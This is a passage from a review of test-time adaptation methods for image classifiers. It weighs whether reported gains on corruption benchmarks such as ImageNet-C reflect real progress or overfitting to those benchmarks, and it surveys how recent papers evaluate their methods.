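| CoTTA | 2022 | 80.7 | 64.4 | 38.9 |
| EATA | 2022 | 81.5 | 68.7 | 48.3 |
| SAR | 2023 | 82.0 | 68.4 | 45.9 |

On ImageNet-C, EATA keeps a clear lead over Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, neither EATA nor SAR beats Tent by more than half a point, which casts doubt on large claims of progress there. The comparison is less fair to CoTTA, which was designed for streams without resets and received a narrower search over settings because it is slow. Yu and colleagues also chose the settings on Gaussian noise, one of the 15 test corruptions. Their rerun cannot detect overfitting to the test images, because it uses the same ones researchers have always used.

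*The Illusion of Progress* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of this kind for CLIP, with 15 methods on 15 datasets, none of them corruption sets. Among the methods that adapt to a single image and then reset, TPT, from 2022, was the most accurate on the ten fine-grained datasets with a ResNet-50, at 57.8%. Six later methods scored between 55.8% and 57.4%, and CLIP without adaptation scored 55.8%. On four variants of ImageNet, the best later method was only 0.4 points ahead of TPT.

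Sheng and colleagues blame copied baselines and inconsistent model checkpoints, text prompts and test procedures. Their results show that a series of papers can report improvements that mostly disappear in a fair comparison, but not whether reusing the test sets is a cause. The conclusion also depends on the model. With SigLIP instead of CLIP, one of the later methods beat TPT by 4.2 points on the same four ImageNet variants.

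Testing methods on new corruptions is another partial check for overfitting. If newer methods had been fitted to the 15 original corruption types, they should lose more of their advantage on other types than batch-norm adaptation, the simplest method, does. Press and colleagues found the opposite. EATA's lead over batch-norm adaptation falls from 10.3 points on ImageNet-C to 7.9 on 3D Common Corruptions, a retention of 77%, and RDumb keeps 63% of its lead. Batch-norm adaptation keeps only 31% of its gain over the source model. This is evidence against overfitting to the original corruptions up to about 2022, though only for one network and the same photographs. Results on ImageNet-C-bar are mixed. DDA lost most of its gain there, but *Uniformity First* reports that its method for CLIP improved accuracy on every corruption type in both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar.

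A direct test would apply the original corruptions to new photographs. Both are available. *Neutralizing Token Aggregation via Information Augmentation for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), for example, uses ImageNet-V2, a set of new images collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. Researchers could apply the 15 public corruption programs to those images, run methods from different years with their published settings, and check whether the newer methods lead by less than they do on ImageNet-C. A drop shared by all methods would only mean that the new photographs are harder. No published study seems to have done this, so the third claim remains open.

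A more obvious way to fit a benchmark is to train on its corruptions. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* presents Drift-TTA, which adds small trainable layers to a network and, before the test, trains them on the same kinds of corruption the benchmark uses. The layers learn to make the features of a damaged image resemble those of a cleaner version. A variant that needs no clean images raised a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by 13.3 points, to 74.9%. The method may be useful when the kinds of corruption are known in advance, but its gain isn't comparable with that of a method first exposed to them at test time. The paper reports its test on four unseen corruptions only in an appendix.

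### Specialized methods and current practice

Corrupted images are a real problem, so a method that corrects them is useful even if it does nothing for sketches, just as TPS is useful for natural shifts despite its small gains on corruptions. Specialization becomes a fault when a paper tests its method only on corruptions but claims that it handles distribution shift in general. Maharana and colleagues advise readers to treat scores from the standard protocol as results for one controlled kind of shift, with a fixed set of corruptions in a fixed order.

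Many recent papers also go beyond the standard protocol. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* combines harder streams with other kinds of shift. *Neutralizing Token Aggregation via Information Augmentation for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* adds artistic renditions, sketches and ImageNet-V2. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) relies mainly on three corruption benchmarks but includes PACS. Sreeram and colleagues keep the standard ImageNet-C streams but add time limits.

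No survey seems to have counted how many papers from 2025 and 2026 use the standard protocol alone. Maharana and colleagues call the reliance on synthetic corruptions "predominant". The papers named here are too few and too selectively chosen to estimate a share, but they suggest that authors now tend to add harder tests while keeping the 15 corruptions as the main one. It is useful to check whether the added tests include the same rival methods with the same tuning, because a dataset on which only the proposed method has a score can't show how the methods rank.
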